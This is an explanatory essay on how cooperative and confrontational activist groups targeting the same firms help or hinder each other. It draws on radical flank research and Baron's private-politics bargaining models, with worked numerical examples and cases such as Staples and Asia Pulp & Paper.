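# Cooperative and confrontational activist groups targeting the same firms: how they help, hinder and compete with each other

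## Why several activist groups target the same firm

Companies that sell paper, run fast-food chains or finance dams often face several activist groups at once. Some groups offer advice, monitoring or a public endorsement, while others organise protests, boycotts and campaigns to embarrass the company. Economists and sociologists study whether protest strengthens or weakens the groups that negotiate, and whether competition for money and recognition sets the two kinds of group against each other.

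Staples, the American office-supply chain, dealt with both cooperative and confrontational groups in March 2014. It had stopped buying from the Indonesian producer Asia Pulp & Paper (APP) in 2008 over deforestation (Mongabay, *APP won't acquire companies that continue to destroy forests*, 2014). In February 2013 APP pledged to stop clearing natural forest, and about a year later Staples began to buy from it again, starting with two products from one mill. Staples told the trade magazine PrintWeek that it would follow APP's progress through independent observers such as Greenpeace and the Rainforest Alliance (*Does progress mean it's time to allow APP in from the cold?*, 2014). The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a separate campaign group, responded with a protest at a Staples store in El Cerrito, California (Environmental Paper Network, *Forest Advocates to Staples*). RAN objected to Staples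 rewarding APP before independent verification, writing that in its experience companies carry out their promises better when the reward comes afterwards (*STAPLES*). In the same statement, it gave Staples some credit for writing environmental and social requirements into the contract.

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, use this episode to illustrate how one group can help another. In their reading, RAN's pressure made Greenpeace a more appealing partner and so strengthened its position with Staples. That is plausible, but the episode does not establish it. Staples had already announced its decision when the protesters arrived, so this protest cannot have produced the monitoring, though earlier campaigns and the prospect of new ones might have. The two groups also had similar aims, since both had endorsed the same list of performance targets for APP. Greenpeace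 had also been confrontational itself. According to its report *One year after a huge milestone for Indonesian forests* (2014), it had campaigned against APP for nearly three years and helped to persuade Mattel and KFC to stop buying APP's paper.

### Private politics and its terms

Economists call this kind of pressure private politics. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) introduced the subject as the study of conflicts that the parties resolve without relying on lawmaking or the courts. Activists engage in private politics when they try to change a firm's conduct by pressing the firm directly instead of going through government, for example by displaying a banner outside a Staples store. Petitioning Indonesia's government for a logging ban is public politics.

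*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) defines a confrontational group as one that demands a change in a firm's practices and threatens a harmful campaign if the firm refuses. The campaign harm, written as *h* in economic models, is the cost of that campaign to the firm. A cooperative group offers expertise, endorsement or legitimacy in return for changed practices. An engagement is an agreement in which a firm works with such a group and changes its practices. Firms may have to compete for an engagement. For example, the World Wildlife Fund picks a single firm in an industry for its Climate Savers programme. A firm's offer, *x*, is the change it proposes in order to win the engagement, measured by what the change will cost the firm.

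An engagement can also shield the firm from confrontational campaigns, though only partly. Walmart began to work with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 2005 and, according to Baron and colleagues, gained expertise, a better reputation and a partial shield. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, which sheltered the company from public disapproval but did not stop the Animal Rights Militia from attacking two of its Californian outlets in 2004. In 2009 PETA itself ended the truce, in a dispute over how to slaughter chickens, and launched a "McCruelty" campaign.

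Firms can also regulate themselves without a partner, making voluntary changes, often to avoid becoming a target. Sometimes these changes follow activist pressure. After RAN targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples, the bank joined three others to write the Equator Principles, a set of standards for project finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries applied them.

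### Radical demands and radical tactics

Much of the older research sorts groups into moderates and radicals, but these labels need care. *Radical Flank Effects*, by the sociologist Herbert Haines, defines a group as radical to the degree that outside audiences regard its objectives, rhetoric and tactics as illegitimate, so the label can change while the group stays the same. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) gives the example of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, whose legal and political campaigns looked radical until the Black Panther Party and similar groups appeared, and then looked moderate.

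The label "radical" can also refer to either a group's demands or its tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, invented animal-rights groups to test the two separately. One group wanted to end all human consumption of animals but held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Another wanted only better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating, but its members blocked traffic and poured blood over delivery trucks. Real radical groups tend to combine extreme demands with extreme tactics, which is why, they say, earlier work had not tried to separate the effects. In their experiments, nearly all of the effect on support for moderate groups came from the tactics. Two studies of "radicals" can therefore reach opposite results without contradicting each other if one looked at groups with sweeping demands and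 the other at groups that destroy property.

A group can be confrontational without being radical. RAN's demand that Staples wait for the audit was modest, and a banner outside one shop is a mild tactic compared with those of the Animal Rights Militia. RAN was still the confrontational group because it put pressure on Staples, while Greenpeace offered the company help.

### The radical flank effect

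The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975, in *The Politics of Women's Liberation*, for revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminists appear respectable by comparison. Haines gave the idea its present name, "radical flank effects", in a 1984 article on the funding of the American civil rights movement. He defined these effects as the helpful or harmful consequences of radicals' actions for moderates, and found that the income of moderate Black organisations rose as a radical movement emerged. According to a 1990 review in *Southern Changes*, he counted an increase in the moderates' outside funding as help and a decrease as harm.

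Radicals can help moderates in two ways. The first is by threatening the firm with losses. A firm that expects to lose *h* if it refuses everybody can make changes costing up to *h* for a cooperative group without being worse off, so long as working with that group keeps the campaign away. If the threatened campaign becomes more damaging, *h* rises, and the cooperative group can obtain more without doing anything new. Economists call a benefit that a third party receives without paying for it a positive externality. The managers don't have to like the cooperative group or think it sensible for this to happen.

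The other way works through perception. A group that sends scientists looks reasonable next to one that blockades offices, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Grandy and Hiatt cite an earlier episode in the Staples case, when the company faced RAN's protests and a boycott and turned to the EDF, whose milder tactics made it an acceptable negotiating partner.

Either mechanism can operate without the other. A little-known group that persuades one large customer to cancel its orders may cost a paper producer a lot of money without changing anyone's opinion of the moderates. A notorious group may make the moderates look sensible without reducing the firm's sales. The EDF episode fits both explanations, since a boycott threatens revenue and also makes the boycotters look extreme, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

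In the negative form of the effect, the public judges the moderates by the radicals' conduct. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* describes it as a backlash in which opponents view every member of a movement equally critically. The moderates then lose money and legitimacy among sympathetic outsiders. Grandy and Hiatt point to animal-rights activism in Britain, where the media attributed the same faults to moderates and radicals, and to the environmental group Earth First, whose reputation suffered after more radical animal-liberation activists joined it.

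They count only a few notable studies that support the negative form, and Simpson and colleagues also find little empirical support for it. This is limited reassurance, because Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, two scholars of civil resistance whom Simpson and colleagues quote, warn that research on the effect "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context". Movements that collapsed in a backlash may attract fewer researchers than movements that won. Both forms may well operate at once on different audiences, with a frightened firm conceding more while embarrassed donors give less.

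### Why groups specialise

Some economic models assume that a single organisation both threatens and rewards the same firm, as PETA has done with McDonald's. But many groups settle into one role, and Baron and colleagues doubt that groups that try to do both, such as Greenpeace, gain any advantage over two separate specialists.

Several groups target the same firm partly because of what companies want from a partner. Davies (2014), *The 2014 GreenBiz NGO Report*, draws on a survey of sustainability executives by the media company GreenBiz. Their top reason for working with non-governmental organisations (NGOs) was good corporate citizenship, with a weighted average of 17 per cent, followed by subject expertise at 16 and credibility at 13. Expertise takes years and scientific staff to build. Credibility with managers depends on their belief that what they disclose in a meeting will not appear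 in a campaign soon afterwards. One respondent advised groups that intend to protest regardless of a company's progress to be "upfront about it". Protection from campaigns was not among the top five reasons, which does not fit well with the idea that companies use partners as a shield. But executives may be reluctant to name that motive, and might count it under credibility.

The executives also rated 30 NGOs on influence, credibility and effectiveness, and GreenBiz sorted the groups into four categories.

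| Category | GreenBiz's description, in brief | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Partner | Corporate-friendly, highly credible, long-term partners | EDF, The Nature Conservancy, World Wildlife Fund |
| Useful Resource | Highly credible sources of frameworks and services | Ceres, World Resources Institute, Natural Resources Defense Council, Greenpeace |
| Brand Challenged | Credible but without influence | Union of Concerned Scientists, National Audubon Society |
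| The Uninvited | Less widely known, or more critics than partners | RAN, Dogwood Alliance, Earth First |

RAN was the only one of the Uninvited to reach the top half for effectiveness. Davies attributes this to its aggressive campaigns against large brands and to the partnerships it forms with those brands once they settle. So executives who would not choose to work with a group may still consider it effective. Of the executives, 52 per cent said that a campaigning NGO had targeted their company in the previous five years, and another 6 per cent had faced a threat that the NGO withdrew after the company engaged with it. Only 5 per cent called the campaigns harmful to their company, while 20 per cent called them highly constructive.

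These figures come from 233 people, 7 per cent of a panel of more than 3,200, and executives who had already dealt with activists were probably more likely to respond. The category "The Uninvited" also combines obscure groups with hostile ones, so it is a poor measure of confrontation.

Legal risk has the same effect as credibility. An organisation with offices, salaried staff and corporate partners has much to lose from a prosecution. PETA calls itself a "legal activist organization", although critics in congressional hearings have accused it of supporting people linked to the Animal Liberation Front, which works outside the law. Earth First, which Davies describes as self-organising and without obvious funding, has far fewer assets that a court could take.

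Donors divide the groups further by supporting different kinds. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established civil rights organisations that worked in education and law. Trade unions backed the more radical groups in the campaign against clothing sweatshops. Conner and Epstein (2007) argue in *Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism* that each role has drawbacks, and conclude that movements need both kinds of organisation. Some of GreenBiz's respondents worried that being known as a trusted partner of corporations could make a group less effective.

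A group's role can change. Hoffman (2009), in *Shades of Green*, argues that it is too simple to divide environmental groups into those that partner with business and those that don't. Conner and Epstein, for example, described Greenpeace in 2007 as increasingly pragmatic. Hoffman (2009) listed its American branch among the "dark green" groups that confront corporations, and in 2014 the GreenBiz panel rated Greenpeace a Useful Resource. One former target told GreenBiz that it now includes Greenpeace in its strategy discussions.

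### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

Do moderate groups get more from firms when other groups confront those firms? If so, do the groups and their donors know this and exploit it? And does rivalry for money and credit undo the gain?

The answer to the second question depends on what a group values. A group with own objectives cares only about the change it wins itself, while one with aggregate objectives cares about the total that all groups win, and so has more reason to fund another group's campaign. Donors can also fund several groups at once. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which pools donations and distributes them among NGOs, gave $97,000 to RAN and more than $100,000 each to the EDF and Greenpeace. Baron and colleagues see such donors as strategic investors in the combination of groups. The grants alone can't confirm this, because a foundation that simply wanted to protect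 forests might have made the same ones. Credit, meaning public or donor recognition that a group caused a concession, gives groups a reason not to help each other, because even when two groups share a victory over a firm, each would prefer to be the one donors recognise.

Formal models can show what follows if firms and groups have certain aims and information, but not whether real firms and groups have them. Experiments can provide some of that evidence. Baron and colleagues used theirs to measure the assumptions of their model, such as whether people notice the externality, and said that it was not a test of the theory. Random assignment lets an experimenter identify a cause, but the participants are playing at being managers and activists, or reading about invented groups for a few minutes.

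Field statistics cover real firms and real money, but the direction of cause is hard to establish. Simpson and colleagues point out that a flank may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already winning the public's attention, and the data would then look the same as if radicals had helped moderates. Grandy and Hiatt also describe research on firms as still in its infancy, with most of what scholars know about the effect coming from campaigns aimed at governments. Case histories can sometimes establish the order of events, as the dates do for the El Cerrito protest, and can record the reasons managers gave, but they cannot show what Staples would have done if RAN had never existed.

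## A bargaining model with one cooperative and one confrontational group

A threatened firm has reason to concede up to *h*, but it may hope that a token change will protect it. In Baron's 2012 model, two firms compete for a single cooperative partner, which drives up their offers. Baron and colleagues extended the model in 2016 to groups that favour particular firms and pay for each other's campaigns.

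*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) modelled a single group that makes both the promise and the threat. When separate groups take these roles, the group that signs the agreement depends on another group to threaten the firm. The newer model includes this threat of losses but not the contrast effect.

### The order of moves

Baron and colleagues set their version in the field of internet privacy. Two invented companies, Adcom and Tracker, identify web users for advertisers by "fingerprinting" their computers. Each could earn 100 from this, but Adcom already has a basic privacy policy that costs it 10. An invented cooperative group, PrivacyPlus, can work with only one of them, and its endorsement brings that company *r* = 20 in extra advertising revenue. A confrontational group, Stryker, campaigns against the other. Both groups want stronger privacy protection,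 and they measure it by the revenue that a company gives up. The game has five moves:

1. PrivacyPlus decides how much money to give Stryker. (In a variant, Stryker moves first and asks for a sum.)
2. Stryker's budget determines the campaign harm, *h*, and the companies learn how large it will be.
3. Adcom and Tracker make their offers at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
4. PrivacyPlus picks a company, which carries out its offer and receives the endorsement.
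5. Stryker campaigns against the other company, which gives in and makes changes that cost it *h*.

Adcom has already paid for its basic policy, so the two companies have the same financial incentives in the game. The policy matters only if it leads one of the groups to view Adcom more favorably.

### The basic offer

Economists solve a game like this backwards from the last move. A company that PrivacyPlus turns down loses *h*. A company that wins the engagement gains *r* and pays for the change it offered, *x*, so it ends with *r* − *x*. Winning is better than losing as long as *r* − *x* is greater than −*h*, or equivalently, *x* is less than *r* + *h*.

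Suppose that the harm is 30 and both companies offer 40. Each has an even chance of winning, which would leave it 20 down, and an even chance of losing, which would leave it 30 down. On average it loses 25. If one of them offers 41 instead, it is sure of the engagement and loses only 21. Its rival then has the same reason to offer 42. The bidding stops when both offer 50, because at that point a company is 30 down whether it wins or loses, and an even higher offer would leave the winner worse off than the target of the campaign. The equilibrium offer is therefore

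*x* = *r* + *h*

With *r* = 20, harm of 30, 45 or 52 produces offers of 50, 65 or 72.

If Stryker did not exist, *h* would be zero and PrivacyPlus would get 20, the value of its own endorsement. The other 30 in an offer of 50 comes from Stryker's threat. In this model, each extra unit of threatened harm gets the cooperative group one extra unit of change, the most favourable form of the radical flank effect.

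The companies gain nothing from the engagement. The winner receives an endorsement worth 20, but the additional privacy protection it provides in return offsets that entire gain. It changes its practices by 50 while the target changes by 30, and both finish 30 worse off. Baron and colleagues conclude that firms cannot escape the effects of activism once a group has threatened them, and that a firm's best hope is to make itself a less attractive target beforehand. This strong conclusion depends on there being two companies and only one place.

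### Paying for the other group's campaign

PrivacyPlus profits from Stryker's threat, so it has a reason to help fund it. Baron and colleagues assume that Stryker has 10 of its own to spend. Spending 10 does 30 of harm, spending 20 does 45, and spending 30 does 52. Each additional 10 adds less harm than the last, and this determines where PrivacyPlus stops giving.

| PrivacyPlus gives | Stryker spends | Harm | Winning offer | Offer minus gift | Offer plus harm, minus gift |
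|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 55 | 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 52 | 72 | 52 | 104 |

If PrivacyPlus has own objectives, the fifth column applies. The first 10 it gives raises the harm, and so the offer, by 15. Another 10 raises them by only 7, so it stops at 10. If it has aggregate objectives, the last column applies. The second 10 then brings 7 from the partner and 7 from the target, 14 in total, so PrivacyPlus gives 20. These choices stay the same if each 10 costs PrivacyPlus 12 in later work, the figure Baron and colleagues used in their instructions to players.

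For the general case, they make harm proportional to spending raised to the power α, which is between 0 and 1. When α is low, extra money soon adds little harm. With α = ½, a campaign needs four times the money to do twice the harm, which is close to the figures in the table. PrivacyPlus now pays a share *g* of whatever Stryker spends. Stryker pays the remaining 1 − *g* of each additional unit and keeps spending until one more unit adds only 1 − *g* of harm.

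Under aggregate objectives, each unit of harm counts twice, once in the partner's offer and once in the target's concession. Spending should therefore continue until one more unit of money adds half a unit of harm. Stryker stops at that point if 1 − *g* = ½, so PrivacyPlus pays half the cost, whatever the value of α.

When each group pursues its own objective, PrivacyPlus counts the harm once and maximises that harm minus its own share of the bill. A larger share, *g*, makes Stryker spend more, but PrivacyPlus also pays more towards what Stryker would have spent anyway. These two effects balance when 1 − 2*g* = (1 − α)(1 − *g*), which gives *g* = α/(1 + α), always below one half. With α = ½, the share is one third. Compared with no subsidy, Stryker then spends 2.25 times as much and does 1.5 times the harm. When PrivacyPlus pays half, Stryker spends four times as much and does twice the harm.

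The shares in the table, one half under own objectives and two thirds under aggregate objectives, are larger than in the general case because Stryker has only 10 and cannot spend more without help. In the general case, it can spend as much as it finds worthwhile. This suggests that support from a cooperative group matters most to a confrontational group that is short of money.

In the variant where Stryker asks for the money, Baron and colleagues assume that it considers what the gift costs PrivacyPlus. With own objectives, Stryker asks for nothing, because it already spends up to the point where spending more would cost as much as the added harm is worth to it. With aggregate objectives, it asks for half. But it is odd to assume that a group that values only its own wins would worry about another group's costs. If Stryker ignored those costs, it would ask for as much as it could get.

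According to Baron and colleagues, cooperative groups that don't send cash can instead lend staff, hold joint press conferences, write letters or endorse the campaign. Donors can produce the same result by moving money from one group to the other. The model leaves out what happens if the companies object. In *Corporate-NGO partnerships in CSR activities*, a review of partnerships between companies and NGOs, Poret (2014) warns that an NGO risks its legitimacy if it takes one company's donations, advocates another's policies and boycotts a third within a short time. Helping to pay for a boycott carries a similar risk. A donor that supports both groups avoids most of this risk, which may be why the strategy suits donors better than it suits the groups.

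### What favouritism does to the offers

In practice, a cooperative group may prefer one firm to another for reasons unrelated to their offers. Baron and colleagues represent this preference by a number, *b*, which PrivacyPlus adds to Adcom's offer when comparing the two. It picks Adcom if *x*_A + *b* is greater than *x*_T, where *x*_A is Adcom's offer and *x*_T is Tracker's. The companies don't know *b*, only that it is equally likely to take any value between *L* and *U*. If *L* is negative, PrivacyPlus may prefer Tracker. The expected value of *b* is the average of *L* and *U*, written here as *m*.

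From the companies' point of view, the probability that PrivacyPlus picks Adcom is

(*U* − *x*_T + *x*_A) / (*U* − *L*)

Each company now weighs two things. Raising its offer by 1 costs it 1 if it wins, and increases its chance of winning by 1/(*U* − *L*). If each responds as well as it can to the other, the offers are

*x*_A = *r* + ⅔*h*_A + ⅓*h*_T − (2*U* − *L*)/3

*x*_T = *r* + ⅔*h*_T + ⅓*h*_A − (*U* − 2*L*)/3

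Here *h*_A and *h*_T are the harms the two companies would suffer from a campaign. A company's offer depends partly on the threat to its rival, because a rival facing a greater threat bids higher and the company has to raise its own offer to compete. When the threats are equal, the equations hold as long as *U* is at least 2*L*. If PrivacyPlus is more certain to favour Adcom than this condition allows, no stable pair of offers of this kind exists.

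Baron and colleagues work through a case in which *b* lies between −2 and 8, so Adcom's expected favour is 3. With *r* = 20 and harm of 30 for both, Adcom offers 44 and Tracker offers 46, and PrivacyPlus picks Adcom 60 per cent of the time. Adcom's advantage lets it offer less and still have a better chance of winning. When the threats are equal, Adcom's offer is always lower than Tracker's by two thirds of the expected favour. PrivacyPlus adds the full expected favour to Adcom's offer, so Adcom stays ahead by the remaining third.

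Both offers are below the 50 of the basic model, almost entirely because of uncertainty. A company that can't be sure of winning with a slightly higher offer has less reason to make one. If *b* lay between −5 and 5, so that neither company expected any favour, each would offer 45. With favouritism, PrivacyPlus receives 44.8 on average. So a cooperative group loses much more from firms' uncertainty about which one it prefers than from having a favourite.

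Stryker can also favour one company by threatening it with less harm than the other. If *b* still lies between −2 and 8, and a campaign would cost Adcom 30 but Tracker 45, Adcom offers 49 and Tracker, which has more to lose, offers 56. The chance that PrivacyPlus picks Adcom falls from 60 per cent to 10. PrivacyPlus picks Adcom more often than not only if the expected favour exceeds the difference in the threats, *h*_T − *h*_A. According to the offer equations, the gap between the offers grows by a third of that difference when Stryker goes easier on Adcom, from 2 to 7 in this example. This contradicts one of the paper's propositions, that the gap shrinks.

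Adcom is still better off than Tracker, even though it will probably face the campaign. Its expected profit exceeds Tracker's by

⅓(*h*_T − *h*_A) + ⅔*m*

which is 7 here. Adcom loses this lead only if the threat against it is greater than the threat against Tracker by more than twice the expected favour.

These figures also show when self-regulation is worth its cost. Suppose Adcom's basic policy, which cost it 10, earned it the groups' favour. If neither group had favoured it and both companies had faced harm of 45, with *b* between −5 and 5, Adcom would have expected to lose 42.5. The goodwill of PrivacyPlus alone reduces that loss to 41.4, a saving of only 1.1, which is far less than the policy cost. If Stryker also lowers its threat against Adcom to 30, the expected loss falls to 29.9, and the policy saves more than it cost. On these numbers, a firm that regulates itself as insurance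 should care much more about impressing its likely attackers than its likely partners.

### Which firms get partners and which get campaigns

In the 2016 version, the target always gives in. Baron's 2012 version also allows for firms that would rather endure a campaign than meet the demand, and compares firms that only maximise profit with socially responsible ones. If the firms would refuse the confrontational group's demand, the cooperative group chooses the responsible firm and the confrontational group campaigns against a profit-maximiser. If the threat is strong enough that they would accept, the cooperative group has no preference between the two types.

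A numerical example gives one possible reason for this pattern. It ignores the endorsement and assumes that the responsible firm values privacy enough to recover a fifth of the cost of every change it makes. The campaign would do harm of 30. If the confrontational group demands a change costing 50, both firms would refuse and take the harm instead. To avoid that harm, the profit-maximiser would offer the cooperative group a change costing up to 30. The responsible firm would go up to 37.5, because a change of that size has a net cost to it of 30, so the cooperative group prefers the responsible firm. If the demand is only 24, both firms would accept it. Neither would offer the cooperative group more than 24 to avoid the demand, so the group has no reason to prefer one firm to the other.

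Baron's result implies that visible campaigns target profit-maximising firms, while responsible firms have partners. In the model, the firms differed before either group approached them, so this pattern doesn't show that partnerships make firms responsible, or that confrontation fails when its targets remain irresponsible. Campaigns also take place only where the threat of one has failed to produce a concession. Firms facing the strongest threats accept the demand without a campaign, so a count of campaigns will understate what confrontational groups achieve.

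### When the shield leaks

Both versions assume that the confrontational group leaves the cooperative group's partner alone. Real shields are weaker, and Baron and colleagues expect a shield to cover only one issue. Walmart's work with the EDF may have persuaded some environmental campaigners to back off, but union-backed groups kept targeting the company for its opposition to unions. Even on a single issue, less extreme confrontational groups may accept the partnership while more radical ones ignore it.

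To see what a leak does to the offer, let λ be the probability that a confrontational group attacks the engaged firm anyway. A firm that wins the engagement now expects to end with *r* − *x* − λ*h*, and a firm that loses it still ends with −*h*. Setting these equal gives

*x* = *r* + (1 − λ)*h*

With *r* = 20 and *h* = 30 as before, the offer is 50 if the engagement blocks every attack (λ = 0), 35 if half of the attacks get through (λ = 0.5) and 20 if all of them do (λ = 1). In the last case, the cooperative group gets only the value of its endorsement, however great the threat from the other group.

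The reason to pay for the campaign disappears sooner than that. A first gift of 10 raises the harm by 15 but the offer by only 15(1 − λ). Once λ exceeds one third, the gift costs more than it brings in, so a cooperative group with own objectives gives nothing. A group with aggregate objectives would still give, because it also counts the 15 that the confrontational group wins from the other firm.

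Collaboration seems to give firms some protection. In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) examined relations between 136 environmental groups and 600 American firms. Firms faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits when they collaborated with a group that was well connected within the movement or known for mobilising its grassroots. The same pattern could arise if firms that campaigners already like find partners more easily, so the researchers relied on differences in willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to conflict.

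In the model, λ depends on which group the firm partners with. A well-connected group can vouch for the firm to potential attackers, and a group with a combative record can do so convincingly. Such groups should be able to demand more from a firm than an expert body that campaigners don't know or trust. This is a reason for groups not to specialise strictly, because some experience of confrontation makes a cooperative group's protection more valuable to the firm.

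### One firm, several partners or firms that act together

The high offers in the model come from rivalry between firms. If a cooperative group faces a single firm, perhaps because only one company makes the product, no other firm can outbid it, so the group and the firm must bargain. In the following illustration, they split the gains from an agreement evenly, with *r* = 20 and *h* = 30 as before.

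The firm will agree to anything up to 50, since it loses 30 without an agreement. A cooperative group with own objectives gets nothing if the talks fail, so it will accept any positive offer, and the two sides settle at 25, halfway between 0 and 50. A group with aggregate objectives also counts the confrontational group's gains as a success. If the talks fail, the confrontational group will attack and win changes worth 30, so the cooperative group won't accept less than that, and the settlement rises to 40, halfway between 30 and 50.

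So a moderate group with its own objectives settles for 25 when confrontation alone would have won 30. Its agreement reduces the total change and helps the firm, which loses 5 instead of 30. This happens whenever the endorsement is worth less than the campaign harm. It cannot happen with two competing firms in the basic model, because their offers never fall below *h*. A confrontational group that accuses a moderate of selling out may therefore be right if the target is a dominant company, but wrong if it has close rivals.

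Most writing on flanks is about what radicals do for moderates, but this example shows the reverse. *Of Small Steps and Big Leaps* uses the term "collaborator effects" for the influence of cooperative groups on what confrontational groups can achieve, and describes this influence as hardly studied.

With a single firm, the incentive to fund the campaign also weakens. The first gift of 10 raises the harm by 15, but a group with own objectives gets only half, 7.5, which is less than the gift, so it keeps its money. A group with aggregate objectives gets the full 15, so it gives 10. It does not give a second 10, because the confrontational group has no other firm to win anything from.

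The firm's bargaining position improves further if it can choose between several cooperative groups. Suppose two groups, each with its own objectives, offer one firm the same endorsement and the same protection from the confrontational group. Each has a reason to accept slightly smaller concessions than the other, and the firm can end up with full protection in return for almost no concessions. A stronger threat from the confrontational group then makes the protection more valuable without bringing either cooperative group any further change by the firm. Poret describes this danger without a formal model, arguing that NGOs compete for corporate partners and may relax their requirements to win them. She calls one form of it "NGO capture", by analogy with regulators who come to serve the industry they oversee.

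Her example is Fairtrade International, which sets standards for goods bought from farmers in poorer countries. To carry its label, a product had to use certified versions of all ingredients available in certified form, and certified ingredients had to make up at least 20 per cent of the whole. The organisation then proposed another label for products with a single certified ingredient (sugar, cocoa or cotton), even if it made up less than 20 per cent. The new label was meant to attract companies that would not pay for full certification, so that more would be bought from certified farmers. Poret sees a high risk that it would devalue the original label. Even so, a weaker standard may produce more change overall if many more firms adopt it. The model's *x* does not capture this, because it measures only what one firm concedes. Baron's later *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* deals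 with markets in which many groups choose among many firms.

Firms can also avoid bidding against each other by acting together. Suppose that Adcom and Tracker agree to offer only 10 each and to share the result. The winner gains 10 and the target loses 30, so together they lose 20 instead of the 60 they would lose by competing. Either could gain by breaking the agreement and offering 11, so they need some way to enforce it, and an industry association can help. Baron and colleagues give the example of the American timber industry, which came under pressure from supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification body. Led by its trade association and working with several NGOs, the industry set up its own standard, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative.

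### Whether firms believe the threat

Every offer in the model depends on the belief that the confrontational group will carry out its threat. This is easy to believe when the target gives in, because Stryker spends 10 and wins changes worth 30. It seems less believable that a group would keep paying for a campaign against a firm that has made clear it will never concede, since harming the firm does nothing for privacy and the money could go to another campaign. A firm that reasons this way will refuse in the hope that the group gives up.

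The firm also has little to lose by waiting, because in the 2016 version conceding hurts it exactly as much as the campaign would. A small doubt about whether the group can sustain its campaign is therefore enough to make resistance attractive. If firms think the group will carry out its threat only half the time, they treat harm of 30 as 15, and their offers fall from 50 to 35. The cooperative group loses as much as it would with a shield that lets half of the attacks through.

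Groups can make their threats more believable by preparing in advance the means to carry them out. According to Baron and colleagues, PETA buys shares in restaurant companies such as McDonald's and Burger King. The companies therefore know during private talks that PETA can put forward a shareholder resolution as part of a public campaign if the talks fail. A reputation for carrying out threats also helps. Attacking one stubborn firm at a loss may be worthwhile if it persuades the next ten to settle, but this incentive is absent from a game played only once.

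Another way to make threats credible is to appoint a leader who would keep fighting even at a loss. Heyes and Oestreich find in a model of environmental regulation that an NGO's funder will typically want a chief whose values differ from the funder's own. If the same holds in private politics, a donor who cares only about results might do well to back a leader angrier than the donor. The firm would believe that leader's threats, but the leader might later be hard to restrain when a good settlement was available.

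The timing of the payment matters for the same reason. In the model, PrivacyPlus pays before the companies make their offers. If it instead promised to support Stryker only after choosing a partner, it would already have its agreement when the time came to pay, and under own objectives it would gain nothing by paying. The companies would foresee this and make lower offers. Under aggregate objectives it would still pay the first 10, which adds 15 to what Stryker wins from the target, but not the second 10, which adds only 7. A cooperative group that wants the full benefit of its ally's threat therefore has to pay before it knows whether any firm will make it a good offer.

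### Groups whose aims conflict

Adcom and Tracker face two groups that want the same thing. Stryker values a privacy rule won by PrivacyPlus as much as one it wins itself, or at worst is indifferent to it. But groups that share a cause can have different goals. Espinosa and Treich (2021), in *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs*, contrast welfarist and abolitionist animal advocacy groups. Welfarists mainly want better conditions for farm animals and lower meat consumption. Abolitionists reject every use of animals and call for a vegan society. An abolitionist may regard a larger cage as worthless, or as harmful if it makes customers comfortable about eating eggs.

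A conflict like this first weakens the shield that a partnership gives the firm. An agreement on cage sizes gives an abolitionist group no reason to spare the egg producer, so λ is close to 1 and the threat adds little to what the welfarists can obtain. The abolitionists might even target the welfarists' partner to discredit the agreement. The producer would then be safer without a partner, and its offer could fall below the value of the endorsement.

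How much the cooperative group is willing to give also depends on its objectives. Let *w* be the value it puts on each unit of change won by the confrontational group, so that *w* = 0 for own objectives and *w* = 1 for aggregate objectives. With the harm figures used earlier and a perfect shield, a first gift of 10 is worth 15(1 + *w*) to the cooperative group, and a second gift of 10 is worth 7(1 + *w*). The group makes each gift only if it is worth more than 10, so it gives 20 in total if *w* is above about 0.43, 10 if *w* is between −⅓ and 0.43, and nothing if *w* is below −⅓.

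In this model, a moderate group can benefit from helping a radical group whose victories it dislikes, as long as the dislike is mild and working with the moderates still protects firms from confrontation. A welfarist group might tolerate a campaign that gets one restaurant chain to drop meat from its menu. It would have more to fear from a campaign that persuaded donors that welfare reforms are a betrayal, but the model doesn't account for the money and support that one group can take from another.

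## Models of many groups competing for targets, donors and credit

In the model with two firms and two groups, both firms know that the cooperative group will partner with one of them and the confrontational group will campaign against the other. Most industries have many more firms than activists can target, so a firm may hope that no group will target it. The confrontational group in the two-group model also starts with its money, whereas real groups have to raise it, often from the same donors. Economists have mostly modeled these two complications separately.

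### Which firms change early and which take the risk

In *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron models a continuum of firms, meaning so many that each differs only slightly from the next. Soft firms, unlike hard ones, are vulnerable to a campaign. A continuum of donors funds the groups, and the number of groups is a result of the model, not an assumption. The groups can be moderate or radical, which here is best understood as a difference in their demands.

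A firm must decide how far to regulate itself before it knows whether a group will target it. A group that targets the firm inspects its practices and then decides whether to campaign. The firm can either change so much that the group would gain too little from a campaign, or risk one. Smaller changes won't prevent a campaign, because groups can't commit in advance to leaving a firm alone.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Baron's. Ten groups each have time to target one of twenty firms, so a firm has an even chance of becoming a target. The groups demand a change that would cost a firm 50. A campaign costs the group 10 and the firm 30, and if it succeeds, the firm must also make the change. If *s* is the chance of success and the firm has already made changes costing *x*, the group's expected gain is *s*(50 − *x*), which no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign once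 *x* reaches 50 − 10/*s*. A firm that does nothing expects to lose ½(50*s* + 30), provided that *s* is high enough to make a campaign worthwhile.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Change that forestalls it | Expected loss from doing nothing | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37.5 | 35 | Takes the risk |
| 50% | 30 | 27.5 | Takes the risk |
| 25% | 10 | 21.25 | Forestalls |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | Ignores the groups |

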